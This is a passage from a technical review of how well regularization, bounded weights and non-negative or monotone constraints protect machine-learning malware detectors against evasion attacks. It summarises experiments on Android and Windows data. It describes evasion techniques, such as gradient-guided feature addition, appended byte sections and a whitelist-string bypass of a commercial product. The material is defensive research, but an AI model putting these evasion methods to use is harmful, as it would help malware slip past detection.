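The comparison is harder to interpret because neither version states which score threshold an altered program had to get below, or whether the success rates exclude malware that the network missed before any change. If the rates include such malware, a network that detects less malware looks easier to evade even if the attack has no effect. Weight decay lowered detection, so this would make it look worse as a defense.

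### What may have gone wrong

The paper does not explain the poor result. Several features of the experiment could have contributed, but nobody has tested them separately, so the explanations below are interpretation.

The penalty acts only after the random projection that compresses the features into 4,000 inputs. Each entry of the projection matrix R is 1 or −1 with a probability of 1/(2√d) each, where d is the number of original features, and 0 otherwise. With d = 50,000, about one entry in 224 is not zero. Each feature therefore feeds about 18 of the 4,000 inputs, and each input combines about 224 features. The network also scales its inputs to unit variance. If s_i is the standard deviation of input i before scaling, the effect of feature j on neuron p in the first hidden layer is

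v_jp = Σ_i R_ij · w_ip / s_i.

An attacker who flips feature j exploits v_jp, but weight decay penalises the weights w_ip. To reduce the influence of one dominant feature, training would have to adjust about 18 weights per neuron, each shared with about 223 other features. Shrinking all the w_ip shrinks every v_jp, but it doesn't single out the features most useful to an attacker.

Scaling the inputs can also turn a single feature flip into a large step. Suppose the 224 features that feed into an input are independent and each occurs in one file per thousand. The standard deviation of that input is then about 0.47, so flipping one feature moves it by about 2.1 standard deviations. The flip moves 18 inputs at once, which gives an L2 distance of about 9 if the other inputs are similar. Smoothness close to a file gives little protection against steps that large.

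The choice of optimizer may also explain the result. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam shrinks weights with a history of large gradients less than others. If the attacker's best features act through those weights, the penalty has less effect on the weights that most need shrinking. However, in the conference paper, Stokes and colleagues describe the baseline as trained by gradient descent with momentum in one section and name Adam in another. If they used gradient descent for the networks with weight decay, this explanation fails. If they used different optimizers for the defended and undefended networks, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

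The margins may have shrunk too. Rescaling all the scores would explain why weight decay didn't help, but not why it made evasion easier. That happens if the margins shrink by a larger factor than the network's sensitivity. Suppose a malicious program has a margin of 2.8 and each of the attacker's best changes lowers the score by 1, so evasion takes three changes. If training with a penalty cuts the margin to 1 and the effect of each change to 0.6, two changes are enough, even though the network is less sensitive. The loss of detection at higher values of D is consistent with this explanation, because a network that separates the classes less cleanly tends to leave more malware near the threshold.

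### Android apps: a consistent gain

Demontis and colleagues studied why attacks prepared on one model work on another. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in regularization strength, so their experiments also test weight decay directly.

The researchers first trained two neural networks to tell handwritten eights from nines, one with a weight decay of 0.01 and one with none. Each had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and was trained on 5,900 images. The researchers then attacked 1,000 test images with full knowledge of the network, and repeated the experiment ten times with different data. The network with weight decay had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under attack. As they increased the weight decay, the average gradient size and the error under attack both fell, which is what the smoothness argument predicts.

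For the malware test they kept the 5,000 most informative features of the DREBIN apps, which lowered the detection rate by about 2 percent on average, and drew the training data for the target models and the attacker's substitutes from 30,000 apps. The settings were as follows:

| Classifier | Weak regularization | Strong regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 200 neurons per hidden layer | Weight decay 0 | Weight decay 0.005 |
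| Linear support vector machine | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary (RBF kernel) | C = 100 | C = 1 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 | α = 10 |

A smaller C or a larger α means a stronger penalty. The attack could only add features, up to 30 in each of 1,000 malicious apps. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.5 percent of benign apps.

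A significance test on the ten repetitions shows how consistent the difference between the two neural networks was. If weight decay had no effect, each repetition would be equally likely to favor either network. A two-sided p-value below 0.01 then requires all ten repetitions to favor the same network, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. Nine out of ten would give a p-value of 0.02. At a budget of five added features, the p-value for the neural networks is below 0.01, so the network without weight decay must have been easier to evade in every repetition. The same holds for the other four kinds of classifier.

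To lower the evasion rate, weight decay must have changed how the network ranks programs, not just rescaled its scores. Each network's threshold was set to give the same false alarm rate, so multiplying all its scores by a constant would not have changed the evasion rate. The Android experiment is therefore the better evidence that plain weight decay can make a malware classifier harder to evade.

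A significance test measures the consistency of a difference rather than its size, so ten wins out of ten could reflect a gap of one percentage point or thirty. Part of the gap could also come from a difference in ordinary detection, because the evasion rate here counts all attacked malware that passes as benign, including apps the detector would have missed without the attack. The researchers limited this effect by choosing settings with similar test accuracy. The false alarm rate of 0.5 percent is 50 times the target in the Windows experiment and would be too high for a commercial product.

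Weight decay can also help attackers, and a vendor can't stop them from using it. In the experiment, a regularized network was usually the better choice for an attacker training a substitute model. With 30 added features, the p-value for this comparison between neural networks is 0.02, which corresponds to the regularized network doing better in nine of ten repetitions. Demontis and colleagues explain that regularized models vary less with their training data, so an attack prepared on one is less likely to exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

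Weight decay worked on the Android network but not on the Windows files, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The Android network received its features directly, without a random projection, so the penalty acted on the weights that an attacker exploits. According to Demontis and colleagues, its comparison network had no regularization, whereas the undefended Windows networks already used dropout. The Android training set was also about 50 times smaller, and a network with little data has more to gain from a technique that limits memorisation. The attacks differed too, since Stokes and colleagues allowed the attacker to remove features.

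The weight decay values aren't directly comparable, because the effect of a given value depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and how the software averages the loss. A decay of 0.005 worked on the Android data, while 0.001 was already too strong for the Windows networks, but the larger value doesn't necessarily mean a heavier penalty.

### What image classifiers add

Weight decay has been tested more often on image classifiers than on malware classifiers. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* re-examines a logistic regression model that separates handwritten threes from sevens. In an earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the model's error from 1.6 to 99 percent. With a strong L2 penalty, the error under the same attack was 64 percent. With an L1 penalty of the same nominal strength, it was 43 percent, but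 the model also had an error of about 4 percent on unaltered images. An L1 penalty roughly ten times stronger reduced the error under attack to 25 percent.

That last model may be a poor choice for malware detection, even though it looks the most secure. The researchers could make a model with a strong L1 penalty do no better than guessing by changing only the few pixels with the largest positive and negative weights. The L2 model held up reasonably well against both attacks. The difference comes from the norms. An L1 penalty limits an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, but it can leave a few weights large, which helps an attacker who makes few, large changes, as malware authors do. Li and colleagues therefore derive weight regularization for malware detectors from a limit on the largest single weight, which neither an L1 nor an L2 penalty targets directly.

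The same researchers also trained a small four-layer network on color photographs in ten classes, with and without L2 weight decay. They attacked both versions in 20 gradient steps, limiting how far each pixel value could move on a scale from 0 to 255. For limits below 16, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate, and the gap peaked at 6.8 points when the limit was 5. Above 16, the network without weight decay did better, but accuracy was only about 15 percent. Weight decay also helped when they swapped pixels at random.

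A greedy gradient attack, of the kind that malware researchers use, was also tested on 100 photographs, with at most 1 percent of the pixel values changed. It succeeded in 26.9 percent of attempts against the small network with weight decay and in 28.4 percent against a far larger network with adversarial training. This comparison is weak evidence about weight decay's effect, because it doesn't include the small network without weight decay.

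A vendor who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone could settle on a poor value for security. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), image networks trained with different amounts of weight decay reached similar accuracy on unaltered images but differed in robustness, with both ordinary and adversarial training. The Windows experiment may also have missed the best strength, since it covered only four, with gaps of up to a factor of ten. The weakest did best, so a still weaker one might have done better, and the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit at weaker strengths.

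More recent evidence is indirect. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies how finely a network divides its input space into regions where its function is linear. Late in training, this division becomes coarser near the data, and robustness to altered images improves at about the same time. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the division became coarser earlier with stronger weight decay. This fits the idea that weight decay simplifies the function, but the link between a coarser division and robustness is a correlation, and the weight decay experiment measured complexity rather than resistance to attack.

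### Few malware tests isolate weight decay

Few studies have directly tested weight decay as a defense against malware evasion. Stokes et al. and Demontis et al. compare networks with and without it, but later comparisons of defenses often omit weight decay, even when they build on the Windows study by Stokes et al.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) reran all six of its attacks on Android data. The first network used 500 features from DREBIN and missed 5.6 percent of the malware before any attack. Adding up to 25 features chosen by gradient raised the miss rate to 32.8 percent, removing features raised it to 25.4 percent, and alternating between the two raised it to 27.0 percent. Adding features at random raised it only to 6.0 percent. In the Windows experiment, removing features was more effective than adding them,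 so the best attack depends on the data as well as the network.

They then tested four defenses, including distillation and ensembles but not weight decay, on a second dataset of 398 apps described by 330 permission features. All three gradient-based attacks from the Windows study evaded the undefended network, the distilled network and the ensemble every time. The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, and a 100 percent evasion rate does not reflect any increase in the number of changes an attacker needs, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Windows study, where ensembles were the strongest defense. On the DREBIN features, distillation failed differently, with the distilled network flagging every benign app as malware.

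*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), by Huang, Verma and colleagues at the security company McAfee, states that traditional techniques such as weight decay and dropout "do not provide a practical defense". The paper tests adversarial training, distillation and two methods that simplify the input, but not weight decay or dropout. Its claim may be right, but the paper adds no new evidence for it.

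Recent work has largely moved on to other defenses. For instance, *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses large language models to choose which features of an app to change, then defends three detectors against the attack by adding 200 altered apps to the training data. It does not compare this defense with weight decay.

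## Does it help to spread the weights evenly over many features?

Spreading the weights evenly helps a linear detector. In the original experiment on Android malware, an attacker who knew the weights needed 15 changes instead of 2 to lower the detection rate to 60 percent. The defense works by limiting each weight, and that limit doesn't carry over directly to a network with several layers.

### Why the largest weights matter

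Flipping k features lowers a linear detector's score f(x) by at most k times the largest absolute weight, max|w_j|, so evasion takes at least f(x)/max|w_j| flips. A defense against an attacker who can flip only a few features should therefore limit max|w_j|, the L-infinity norm of the weights.

Detector A, whose largest weight is −3, gives a malicious app a score of 2.8, so an attacker can evade it by adding one feature. The absolute weights of the five features the attacker can add sum to 3.8. Suppose detector B gives the app the same score but spreads the same total evenly, with a weight of −0.76 on each of the five features. Adding them one by one lowers the score to 2.04, 1.28, 0.52 and −0.24, so evasion takes four additions.

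An attacker who can add all five features brings both detectors to a score of −1. Spreading the weights increases the number of changes needed for evasion, which helps only if the attacker can't make that many.

An ordinary L2 penalty also favors detector B, but it depends on the sum of squared weights over all features. A single large weight can be a small part of that sum. One weight of 2.5 adds 6.25, as much as 10,000 weights of 0.025. Training may therefore keep a dominant weight if that weight lowers the error enough, and only a limit on each weight prevents this.

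### A support vector machine with bounded weights

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a paper that precedes their study of why attacks transfer, built such a limit into the linear support vector machine that the DREBIN detector uses. Their version, Sec-SVM, minimises

½ · Σ_j w_j² + C · Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i · f(x_i))

subject to l_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j for every feature j.

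The first term is the squared L2 penalty. The second is the hinge loss over the training apps, where y_i is 1 for malware and −1 for benign apps and C sets how much errors count. Only the bounds l_j and u_j are new. A penalty on the L-infinity norm would have a similar effect, but Demontis and colleagues chose bounds because they can differ between features that are easy and hard for an attacker to change. The theorem of Xu and colleagues also supports limiting individual weights, since it translates disturbances measured by the L1 norm into an L-infinity penalty.

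The objective stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with one extra step:

1. Start from random weights within the bounds.
2. Estimate the gradient of the objective from a small random subset of the apps.
3. Move the weights against the gradient, with a search for a good step size.
4. Set any weight that has left its bounds back to the nearest bound. The constant b has no bounds.
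5. Repeat until the objective hardly changes.

The hinge loss penalizes any malicious app that scores below 1, so training can't meet the bounds simply by shrinking all the weights. With an upper bound of 0.2 and b = 0, an app needs at least five suspicious features to score 1, which forces training to use more than the few most indicative features. If the bounds are too tight, many malicious apps can't reach 1 and the classifier detects less malware.

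Tight bounds also push most weights to the upper or lower bound, so the detector uses nearly all its features. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity. A detector with few non-zero weights is compact and easy to explain, but an attacker needs to change only a few features to evade it.

### The tests on Android malware

The researchers used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from a version of the DREBIN data, and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. In each of ten repetitions, they trained on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 as the attacker's own data, and tested on the rest. They also took about 1,500 malicious apps from a second collection, Contagio, and ran them through seven settings of DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to hinder reverse engineering. This produced about 10,500 altered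 apps.

They compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary support vector machine and with MCS-SVM, an earlier method for evening out weights. MCS-SVM trains 50 linear support vector machines, each on a random 80 percent of the training apps and a random half of the features, and averages their outputs. The average of linear functions is linear, so the result is a single linear detector with averaged weights. A dominant feature is missing from about half of the 50 machines, which give weight to other features instead, so averaging roughly halves the dominant feature's weight. Li and colleagues classify MCS-SVM as ensemble learning and Sec-SVM as weight regularization, although both produce one linear detector with flatter weights.

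All three methods used C = 1, so the ordinary support vector machine had the same L2 penalty as Sec-SVM. Comparing the two shows what the bounds add to plain L2 regularization.

Demontis and colleagues considered five scenarios, in order of how much the attacker knows:

| Scenario | What the attacker has | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | Leaves the malware unchanged |
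| Obfuscation | Nothing | Runs the malware through DexGuard |
| Mimicry | The feature set and other apps | Adds features that are more common in benign apps and removes those more common in malware |
| Limited knowledge | Also the learning algorithm | Trains a substitute detector and attacks that |
| Perfect knowledge | The detector's weights | Changes the features with the largest weights |

They ran the last three attacks in two versions, one that could only add features and one that could also remove them from the code, though never from the manifest. All of them edit feature vectors. For a linear detector with independent binary features, the best possible attack changes features in order of weight, from largest to smallest, so an attack that uses the true weights gives the actual worst case for each budget.

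Without an attack, MCS-SVM was the most accurate, detecting more than 96 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The ordinary support vector machine and Sec-SVM were slightly less accurate. A version of Sec-SVM restricted to manifest features, which the attacker can't remove, was much less accurate. Obfuscation with DexGuard did little damage to any detector, and detection never fell below 90 percent. DexGuard leaves the manifest mostly intact, and its changes aren't aimed at a particular detector.

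The bounds made the most difference against attackers with perfect or limited knowledge. With perfect knowledge, an attacker needed two changes to lower the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60 percent, and 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, but these numbers give a factor of 7.5. They don't say whether the attacker in this comparison could remove features as well as add them.

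Averaged over the ten repetitions, the largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector, 1 in MCS-SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If the margins were the same and the attacker could always use a feature with the largest weight, evading Sec-SVM would take five times as many changes as evading the ordinary detector. Part of the remaining difference may come from the bounds on negative weights, which turned out tighter than those on positive weights. Adding a benign-looking feature therefore lowered the score less than removing a suspicious one, and attacks on Sec-SVM consisted mainly of removals. This favors the defender because removing features from a real app is harder than adding them.

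The researchers chose the bounds by cross-validation, scoring each candidate by its detection rate without attack plus 0.01 times its average detection rate under a perfect-knowledge attack. Losing one percentage point of detection without attack therefore cancels a gain of 100 points under attack. As a result, one can infer little from the chosen bounds about how much robustness a vendor could get by accepting a larger loss of detection without attack.

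Mimicry was less effective than the better-informed attacks, but after many changes it made the feature vectors of malware almost identical to those of benign apps. No training method could then separate the two using those features, and Demontis and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the features rather than of the detector. They also call Sec-SVM's performance under the two better-informed attacks unsatisfying. According to Li and colleagues, attacks that modify real apps later defeated Sec-SVM.

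### From one layer to a network

The bound works for a linear detector because each feature acts on the score through a single weight. In a network, a feature reaches the output along many paths, and their effects add up. In the network of Grosse and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, 40,000 paths lead from each feature to each output score. If no weight exceeds r in absolute value, flipping one feature changes

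- each neuron in the first layer by at most r,
- each neuron in the second layer by at most 200 · r²,
- each raw output score by at most 40,000 · r³.

With r = 0.5, the largest weight in Sec-SVM, the limit on how far one feature can move an output score is 5,000. To guarantee that no feature moves a score by more than 0.5, r would have to be about 0.023.

The actual effect is usually far smaller, because some neurons are off and paths with opposite signs cancel. But cancellation can also make some features more influential than others even when all the weights have the same absolute value. Suppose two hidden neurons are both on, and each enters the score with a weight of −0.5. Feature 1 connects to them with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and feature 2 with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Feature 1 then lowers the score by 0.5, while feature 2 has no effect.

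Limiting the largest weight is appropriate only in the first layer, where flipping one feature changes a single input. That flip can change the outputs of all 200 first-layer neurons, and when all of a neuron's inputs change, its sensitivity depends on the sum of its absolute weights. If each first-layer weight is at most r in absolute value, and the absolute weights entering each neuron of the next two layers sum to at most s₂ and s₃, respectively, then a single flip can change a raw score by at most r · s₂ · s₃. This guarantee holds for every input, but like the product of spectral norms, it may be very loose, and tight limits may prevent the network from learning combinations of features.

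Demontis and colleagues left nonlinear detectors to future work. They suggest using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two apps are, to compute new features for each app, and then training a linear detector with bounded weights on those features. This has the same problem, because one change to an app can alter many of its similarities to other apps at once, and the bounds limit the effect of each similarity rather than of each original feature.

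### Measuring evenness in nonlinear detectors

Evenness can instead be measured in the influence of the features. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, used attributions for this, which are numbers that state how much each feature contributes to the score of a given app. They compared three kinds:

- Gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to the feature.
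- Gradient*Input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value, so features that the app lacks count as zero.
- Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from an empty app to the actual one, then multiplies by the feature's value.

They summarised the evenness of the attributions r₁, …, r_m in two ways. The simpler measure, E2, is the average absolute attribution divided by the largest:

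E2 = (1/m) · Σ|r_i| / max|r_i|.

The other measure, E1, uses F(k), the share of the total that the k largest attributions account for:

E1 = 2/(m − 1) · (m − Σ_k F(k)).

E1 and E2 both equal 1 when all attributions are the same size. If a single feature has all the influence, E1 is 0 and E2 is 1/m. For the five weights in detector A, E1 is 0.26 and E2 is 0.25, while detector B scores 1 on both.

Melis and colleagues applied these measures to five detectors: the ordinary support vector machine, Sec-SVM, logistic regression, a ridge classifier, and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. Only the last is nonlinear, and none is a neural network. They trained on 60,000 apps at a time from the DREBIN data and from a newer collection, Tesseract, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could only add features.

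Without an attack, Sec-SVM again detected slightly less malware than the other classifiers, but it held up best under attack. On both datasets, the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it. Its robustness in the original experiment therefore doesn't depend on counting removals.

Two malicious apps illustrate the measures. One belongs to FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The RBF detector gave its most influential feature 10.4 percent of the total attribution, and Sec-SVM gave its own 3.5 percent. E2 was 0.22 for the RBF detector and 0.66 for Sec-SVM. The other app belongs to the Plankton family. For this app, E2 was 0.26 for the RBF detector and 0.53 for Sec-SVM. Evading the RBF detector took 31 added features, and evading Sec-SVM took 39. The detector with the more even attributions was therefore harder to evade, but its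 E2 was about twice as high while evasion took only about a quarter more added features.

To test the link more broadly, Melis and colleagues computed a robustness score for each app by averaging e^(−loss) over a range of budgets. The score is close to 1 if the detector still confidently flags the altered app and close to 0 if the app evades it easily. On DREBIN, the correlation between this score and E1, computed from Gradient*Input, ranged from 0.47 for the ridge classifier to 0.80 for the RBF detector. On Tesseract it was weaker for the linear detectors, ranging from 0.18 for the ridge classifier to 0.61 for Sec-SVM. Melis and colleagues write that all the correlations on Tesseract were significant at the 0.01 level, but their table gives p-values for the ridge classifier only as below 0.1.

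The plain gradient was not a useful guide to how easily an app could be disguised. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so no correlation can be computed. For the RBF detector on Tesseract, the correlation with E1 was −0.78, so apps with a more even gradient tended to be easier to disguise.

These correlations compare apps within a single detector, so they don't show that spreading a detector's weights more evenly makes it more robust. Gradient*Input also counts only the features that an app already has, and an add-only attacker can't change those. In a linear detector, that attacker chooses from nearly the same weights for every app, so the differences in robustness between apps must come largely from their margins. The correlations probably arise because apps with many suspicious features have both even attributions and high scores.

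Melis and colleagues also made a comparison that fits the original question better, between whole detectors. They compared each detector's average evenness with its mean detection rate when the attacker adds 1 to 50 features. They again found a positive correlation when evenness was measured with Gradient*Input or Integrated Gradients, mostly with p-values below 0.01. But the comparison covers only five kinds of detector, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was designed to have even weights, so the correlation may largely reflect Sec-SVM's success.

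Computing attributions takes one or a few gradients per app, whereas simulating an attack on a nonlinear detector can take thousands. Melis and colleagues therefore propose using the evenness of attributions as a quick way to choose between detectors. They also suggest adding a penalty on uneven attributions to the training loss, but did not test it. The penalty could also apply to a neural network, because attributions capture the combined effect of all the paths from a feature to the output.

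### Bounded weights and malware that changes over time

Malware also changes over time, even when no one is attacking a particular detector. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) bounded the classifier's weights to counter this drift. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, all from the collection used in Tesseract.

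Their method, SVM-CB, bounds the weights of only the features that cause the most decay. It first trains an ordinary linear support vector machine. For each feature j, it then fits a straight line to the share of training malware that has the feature each month, and multiplies the slope m_j by the weight w_j. The product estimates how much the feature changes the average malware score per month. A large negative value can come from a benign feature becoming more common in malware, such as the address www.google.com (weight −0.44), or from a suspicious feature becoming rarer, such as one for apps that react when the user unlocks the phone (weight 0.80). An evasion attack makes the same two kinds of change by adding benign features and removing suspicious ones.

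About 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the decay. Angioni and colleagues retrained the detector with these features' weights limited to 0.8 in one version and 0.2 in another. The ordinary detector caught 76.4 percent of malware at first, but only 28.8 percent in month 16 and 45.3 percent in month 21. The 0.8 version fell from 69.4 percent to 43.2 percent in month 22. The 0.2 version started below 70 percent, stayed mostly between 50 and 60 percent, and fell to 35.8 percent near the end.

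As with Sec-SVM, detection is lower at the start but declines more slowly. However, the researchers chose the limits by hand and tested no evasion attack, so the result doesn't show that SVM-CB resists an attacker who knows its weights. The limits apply to only 100 features, so the others can still have large weights, which such an attacker could exploit.

The bounds may not explain the whole difference either. Angioni and colleagues list 20 of the unstable features, and only two had a weight above 0.8 in the ordinary detector, so the looser limit would have changed few of them directly. Yet the detector with that limit started 7 percentage points lower and declined more slowly. Its training objective, as they state it, also drops the ordinary support vector machine's L2 penalty. This or the different training algorithm may have contributed.

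## Does penalising negative weights stop attacks that only add features?

Penalising negative weights doesn't reliably stop attacks that only add features, but prohibiting them entirely does. If no weight in the network is negative, adding features can never lower the malware score. Prohibiting negative weights also lowers detection, because no feature can then count as evidence that a program is benign.

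### A guarantee from signs alone

Take a network with one output, the malware score, in which every weight is zero or more and every activation function is non-decreasing, as ReLU is. Let x be a program's feature vector and x′ the vector after the attacker has added features, so x′_j ≥ x_j for every feature j. The proof takes three steps:

1. The sums that enter the first layer change by W₁(x′ − x). Neither W₁ nor x′ − x has a negative entry, so no sum falls.
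2. A non-decreasing activation function never turns a larger sum into a smaller output, so no first-layer output falls.
3. These outputs are the inputs of the next layer, where the same argument applies, and so on up to the score.

Therefore f(x′) ≥ f(x). The constants b cancel in the first step, so they may have any sign. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that a one-layer detector with a threshold of zero must have a negative constant, because it would otherwise flag every file. With a negative constant, the detector calls a file benign unless its suspicious features together outweigh the constant.

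The proof depends on the sign of the weights, not their size, so even a single weight of −0.001 voids the guarantee, while a weight of 1,000 does not. Penalties on weight magnitude can at best rule out evasion by attacks that make no more than a certain number of changes.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested both kinds of limit on apps from Google Play. The researchers trained two linear detectors with the same algorithm, allowing weights between −0.5 and 0.5 in the first (the Sec-SVM design) and between 0 and 2 in the second. Their white-box attacker could graft up to 100 pieces of benign code into each malicious app. They simulated each graft by adding the features it would introduce. The attack's evasion rate was 100 percent against the first detector and zero against the second. The second had a slightly lower F1 score, 23.6 percent compared with 26.9 percent.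 F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

The proof also applies only to networks with a single output. The network of Grosse and colleagues has two, z₀ for benign and z₁ for malicious, and compares them with a softmax. If adding a feature raises z₀ by 3 and z₁ by 1, the predicted probability of malware falls even though no weight is negative. Fleshman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any non-negative network with a softmax has an unconstrained equivalent, so the constraint by itself does not protect such a network.

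### Why a soft penalty leaves a gap

Kouzemtchenko compares evasion to exploiting a rule of the form "A and B and not C means malware", which an attacker can evade by adding C. To keep a network from learning such rules, he modified the design of Grosse and colleagues to have a single output and no negative weights. He then attacked the modified network on DREBIN by adding manifest features.

The attack had an evasion rate of 96.7 percent against his undefended copy of the network and zero against the constrained network. Both networks missed 6.29 percent of the malware before any attack, but the constraint raised the false positive rate from 0.21 to 0.75 percent. At an equal false positive rate, the constrained network would probably have missed more malware than the undefended one. The comparison is slightly imperfect because he trained the constrained network for 30 passes over the data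 and the undefended one for 10. However, the zero evasion rate doesn't depend on this particular attack, because the proof covers every way of adding features.

Some negative weights help distinguish benign apps from malware, so Kouzemtchenko tried to recover accuracy by penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them. He tested combinations of N1, an L1 penalty on negative weights, and N2, the L2 version. The best network used N1 with a strength of 0.67 and no N2, but it did worse than the constrained network on every measure. It appears to be the one he reports with an evasion rate of 18.86 percent, a false negative rate of 11.15 percent and a false positive rate of 1.71 percent. N2 gave no meaningful resistance to evasion.

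His explanation is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one. Suppose a feature enters a hidden neuron with a weight of −3, and the neuron enters the score with a weight of 1. Dividing the neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 300, and multiplying its outgoing weight by 300, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the neuron stays on, adding the feature still lowers the score by 3. But the incoming weight is now −0.01, so its N1 penalty drops from 3 to 0.01 and its N2 penalty from 9 to 0.0001. Neither penalty applies to the outgoing weight of 300, because it is positive. Training can therefore reduce the penalty almost to zero without making the network harder to evade.

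Like any L2 penalty, N2 has little effect on weights near zero, so it tends to leave many small negative weights, each of which a later layer can amplify.

Kouzemtchenko tried two remedies. One penalised the neurons' activation values, and the other penalised every negative product of an input and a weight inside a layer's sum. Neither significantly improved the results. The second remedy's failure is weak evidence against his explanation, because that penalty doesn't prevent the amplification. In the example, the product in the first layer is still only −0.01, and the large weight acts one layer later, where the products are positive.

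The usual random initialisation makes about half the weights negative, so training spends much of its time reducing the penalty. He also tried starting from the absolute values of the random weights, which made training faster but did not significantly improve the resulting networks.

Constraining only some of the layers fails for a similar reason. Herzog and colleagues retrained the network of Grosse and colleagues with non-negative weights in the output layer alone. Their white-box attack still had an evasion rate of 100 percent, because added features could lower the values that reached the output layer. The partial constraint also cut the F1 score from 37.5 to 17.5 percent.

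### Appended bytes

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reports an attack on the commercial anti-virus product Cylance, which combined a learned detector with a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the whitelist from the product and inserted strings from it into malicious files, which Cylance then classified as benign. The paper describes robust learning methods, including non-negative and monotone ones, as among the few workable defenses in this case.

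The proof needs a small change for a network that reads raw bytes, because bytes aren't features that are present or absent, and the vectors that represent them can have negative entries. MalConv keeps only the strongest response of each of its 128 filters. Appending content gives each filter more places to respond, which can raise its maximum but not lower it. The score can't fall either if all the later weights are non-negative and the new bytes don't replace anything the filters were already responding to.

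Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv on two million files, with and without non-negative weights. They attacked 1,000 malicious files by appending an unused section and using the gradient to choose its bytes, increasing the section's size until the evasion rate stopped changing. Against the ordinary network, 95.4 percent of the files evaded detection. The other 4.6 percent had scores that were rounded to exactly 1, which left the attack without a gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could avoid this by removing the final sigmoid function before computing the gradient.

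The attack still got 0.6 percent of the files past the non-negative network, because of the symbol MalConv uses to pad short files. Malicious files in the training data were smaller than benign ones on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Appending a section replaces some of the padding, which in terms of the proof removes a suspicious feature. The attack worked only on small files, where the new section made up half of the resulting file. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones, which confirms that the choice of bytes wasn't responsible. Fleshman and colleagues propose holding the padding symbol's vector at zero during training, so that padding carries no information.

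They found no such leak in a simpler detector, a logistic regression on the presence or absence of six-byte sequences. Adding the 41 most benign sequences let every malicious file evade the ordinary version. With non-negative weights, no sequence could lower the score, so the attack failed completely.

### Features that can only rise

As the padding symbol illustrates, the guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes never lower any input to the network. Whether they do depends on how the defender defines the features.

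Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, examined this condition for Windows programs. Their detector isn't a neural network but a sum of many small decision trees, trained so that raising a feature never lowers the score. A classifier with this property is called monotone, and a network with non-negative weights and a single output is one example. They kept 8 of 13 categories of features, in some cases only after redefining them:

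- Removing a trusted company's digital signature is easy, and obtaining one is hard. The feature is therefore 1 if the signature is missing, so removing it raises the feature.
- An attacker can easily switch from one packing tool to another, which would turn one feature off and another on. A single feature for "any packer" replaces them.
- A program can load the same library function when it starts or while it runs. One feature covers both, so switching between them changes nothing.
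- Counts of file operations become a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files", because an attacker can add operations more easily than remove them.

They dropped features that an attacker can change freely in both directions, such as the network addresses that a program contacts.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that if the classifier is monotone and no change available to the attacker lowers any feature, then no sequence of these changes, whatever their number or size, can turn a detected program into an undetected one.

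Many common features can decrease even when an attacker only adds content to a file. EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows programs, includes histograms that record each byte value's share of the total. If a byte value makes up 10 percent of a file and the attacker doubles the file's length with other bytes, that share falls to 5 percent.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malware samples and counted a network as resisting on a sample if all eight failed. With EMBER features, a monotone network resisted on 71.5 percent of samples and an ordinary network on 82.0 percent. In this test, constraining the network without choosing suitable features therefore gave no protection.

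They then picked 40 features that are hard to lower without a program's source code, such as the number of sections. The monotone and ordinary networks both resisted every attack when trained on these features, so the resistance evidently came mostly from the choice of features. The constraint added a proof but no measured resistance. The proof may still be useful, since each attack had only 60 seconds per sample and no access to the network's weights. But obtaining it sharply lowered the area under the curve (AUC), from 89.9 to 69.0 percent. AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

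### The cost in detection

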